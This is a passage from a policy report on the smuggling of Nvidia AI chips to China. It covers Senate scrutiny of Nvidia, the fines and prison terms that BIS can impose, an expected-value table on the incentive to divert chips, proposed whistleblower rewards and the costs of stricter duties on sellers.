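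Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, and asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight". According to Hendrix's transcript, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors about his sales to China, and asked why the government had let him put profits ahead of security. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, called for subpoenas for Nvidia's directors.

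Huang also announced two new posts at Nvidia, chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a new board committee on national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to him. Compliance staff could turn to the committee if a senior colleague pressed them to release an order, though this would help less if that colleague sat on the board, as Supermicro's Liaw did.

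CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites a source who alleges that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. The allegation is serious, but the source is anonymous and BIS helped to lead the investigation behind the Supermicro indictment. The Senate committee wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he refuses.

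### Penalties and the incentive not to look

The maximum American civil fine per violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials the maximum of $252 million for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese firm. According to the Free Press Journal, David Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement unit, still thinks the penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors".

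A rough calculation shows why he might be right about some companies. Suppose a firm makes a diverted sale worth $1 million and has a 25 percent chance of getting caught, which is Epoch AI's guess for the share of diversion that is discovered. With the maximum fine of $2 million, the expected penalty is $500,000.

| | Profit on the sale | Expected fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker with a 10% margin | $100,000 | $500,000 | Loses $400,000 |
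| Chip designer with a 70% margin | $700,000 | $500,000 | Gains $200,000 |

The calculation uses hypothetical margins and leaves out prison, bad publicity and the loss of export privileges. It also assumes that the firm could not have sold the chips to anybody else, but while chips are scarce, as they are now, an honest customer would usually pay the same price. A company therefore gains little by not looking closely at its buyers. This could change if supply catches up, or for chip models that sell badly.

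A sales manager has different incentives, because an honest replacement order and its bonus may go to a colleague. The employer can change these incentives by paying the bonus only after someone outside sales confirms that the servers are running at the declared site.

Individuals who smuggle chips can face prison. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025 and a total of 2,668 months of imprisonment, an average of 41 months per conviction. But those convicted include companies, gun smugglers and people connected with drug trafficking, so the average is a poor guide to the sentence a chip smuggler should expect.

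Fines also help BIS argue for its budget. Lutnick told a House committee in April that new agents would pay for themselves (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). In fiscal 2025 the enforcement unit cost $87 million and produced $192 million in penalties, plus forfeitures. However, $95 million of that came from one settlement, with the software company Cadence Design Systems. Justifying its budget this way may also lead BIS to favor cases against rich companies over cases against small brokers with nothing to seize.

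BIS can learn about violations from banks, freight companies, whistleblowers and sellers that report themselves, according to Mondaq's *BIS Investigations*. A company that discloses a violation voluntarily can expect a lower fine, which encourages companies to report problems they have found but does little to make them look for problems.

Rewards could encourage people who see diversion happen to report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from April 2025, proposed paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million. A large legal reward might have persuaded the Supermicro manager in the Keelung case to report the scheme rather than take a share of the proceeds, as he allegedly did. But a foreign employee would first want to know that he was eligible and would be safe.

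### The argument over stricter duties

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, often through shell companies in places with little enforcement, and called for more officers and better computer systems at BIS. These would cost little compared with the value of the smuggled chips. The 2027 budget request works out at about $450,000 for each enforcement position, not much more than the price of one of the servers that Malaysia seized in October.

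Stricter duties for sellers would delay honest customers. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, when it handled about 30,500. The new requirement for Southeast Asia and Brazil will add more applications. A small cloud company that waits two months for its servers may lose business to a larger rival with an American parent company.

Huang argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI systems on American technology. The concern is reasonable, although he has an obvious financial interest in it. Nvidia removed more than half of its authorised Asian customers in July. Some of them were presumably honest, and a company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a good reason to try Huawei. Losing these customers hardly affects Nvidia's revenue while it can sell everything it makes, but it might later if they have written their software for Chinese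 chips.

Congress noted in 2018 that export controls work less well when only one country imposes them on widely available goods. That applies strongly to the cheap chips found in Russian missiles, but less to Nvidia's best accelerators, which have few substitutes.

The burden depends largely on which orders the rules cover. Asking an electricity company to confirm the power supply for a $170 million order would take a few days and might have exposed several of the schemes that prosecutors describe, but requiring the same proof from a university that wants two servers would mostly create paperwork.
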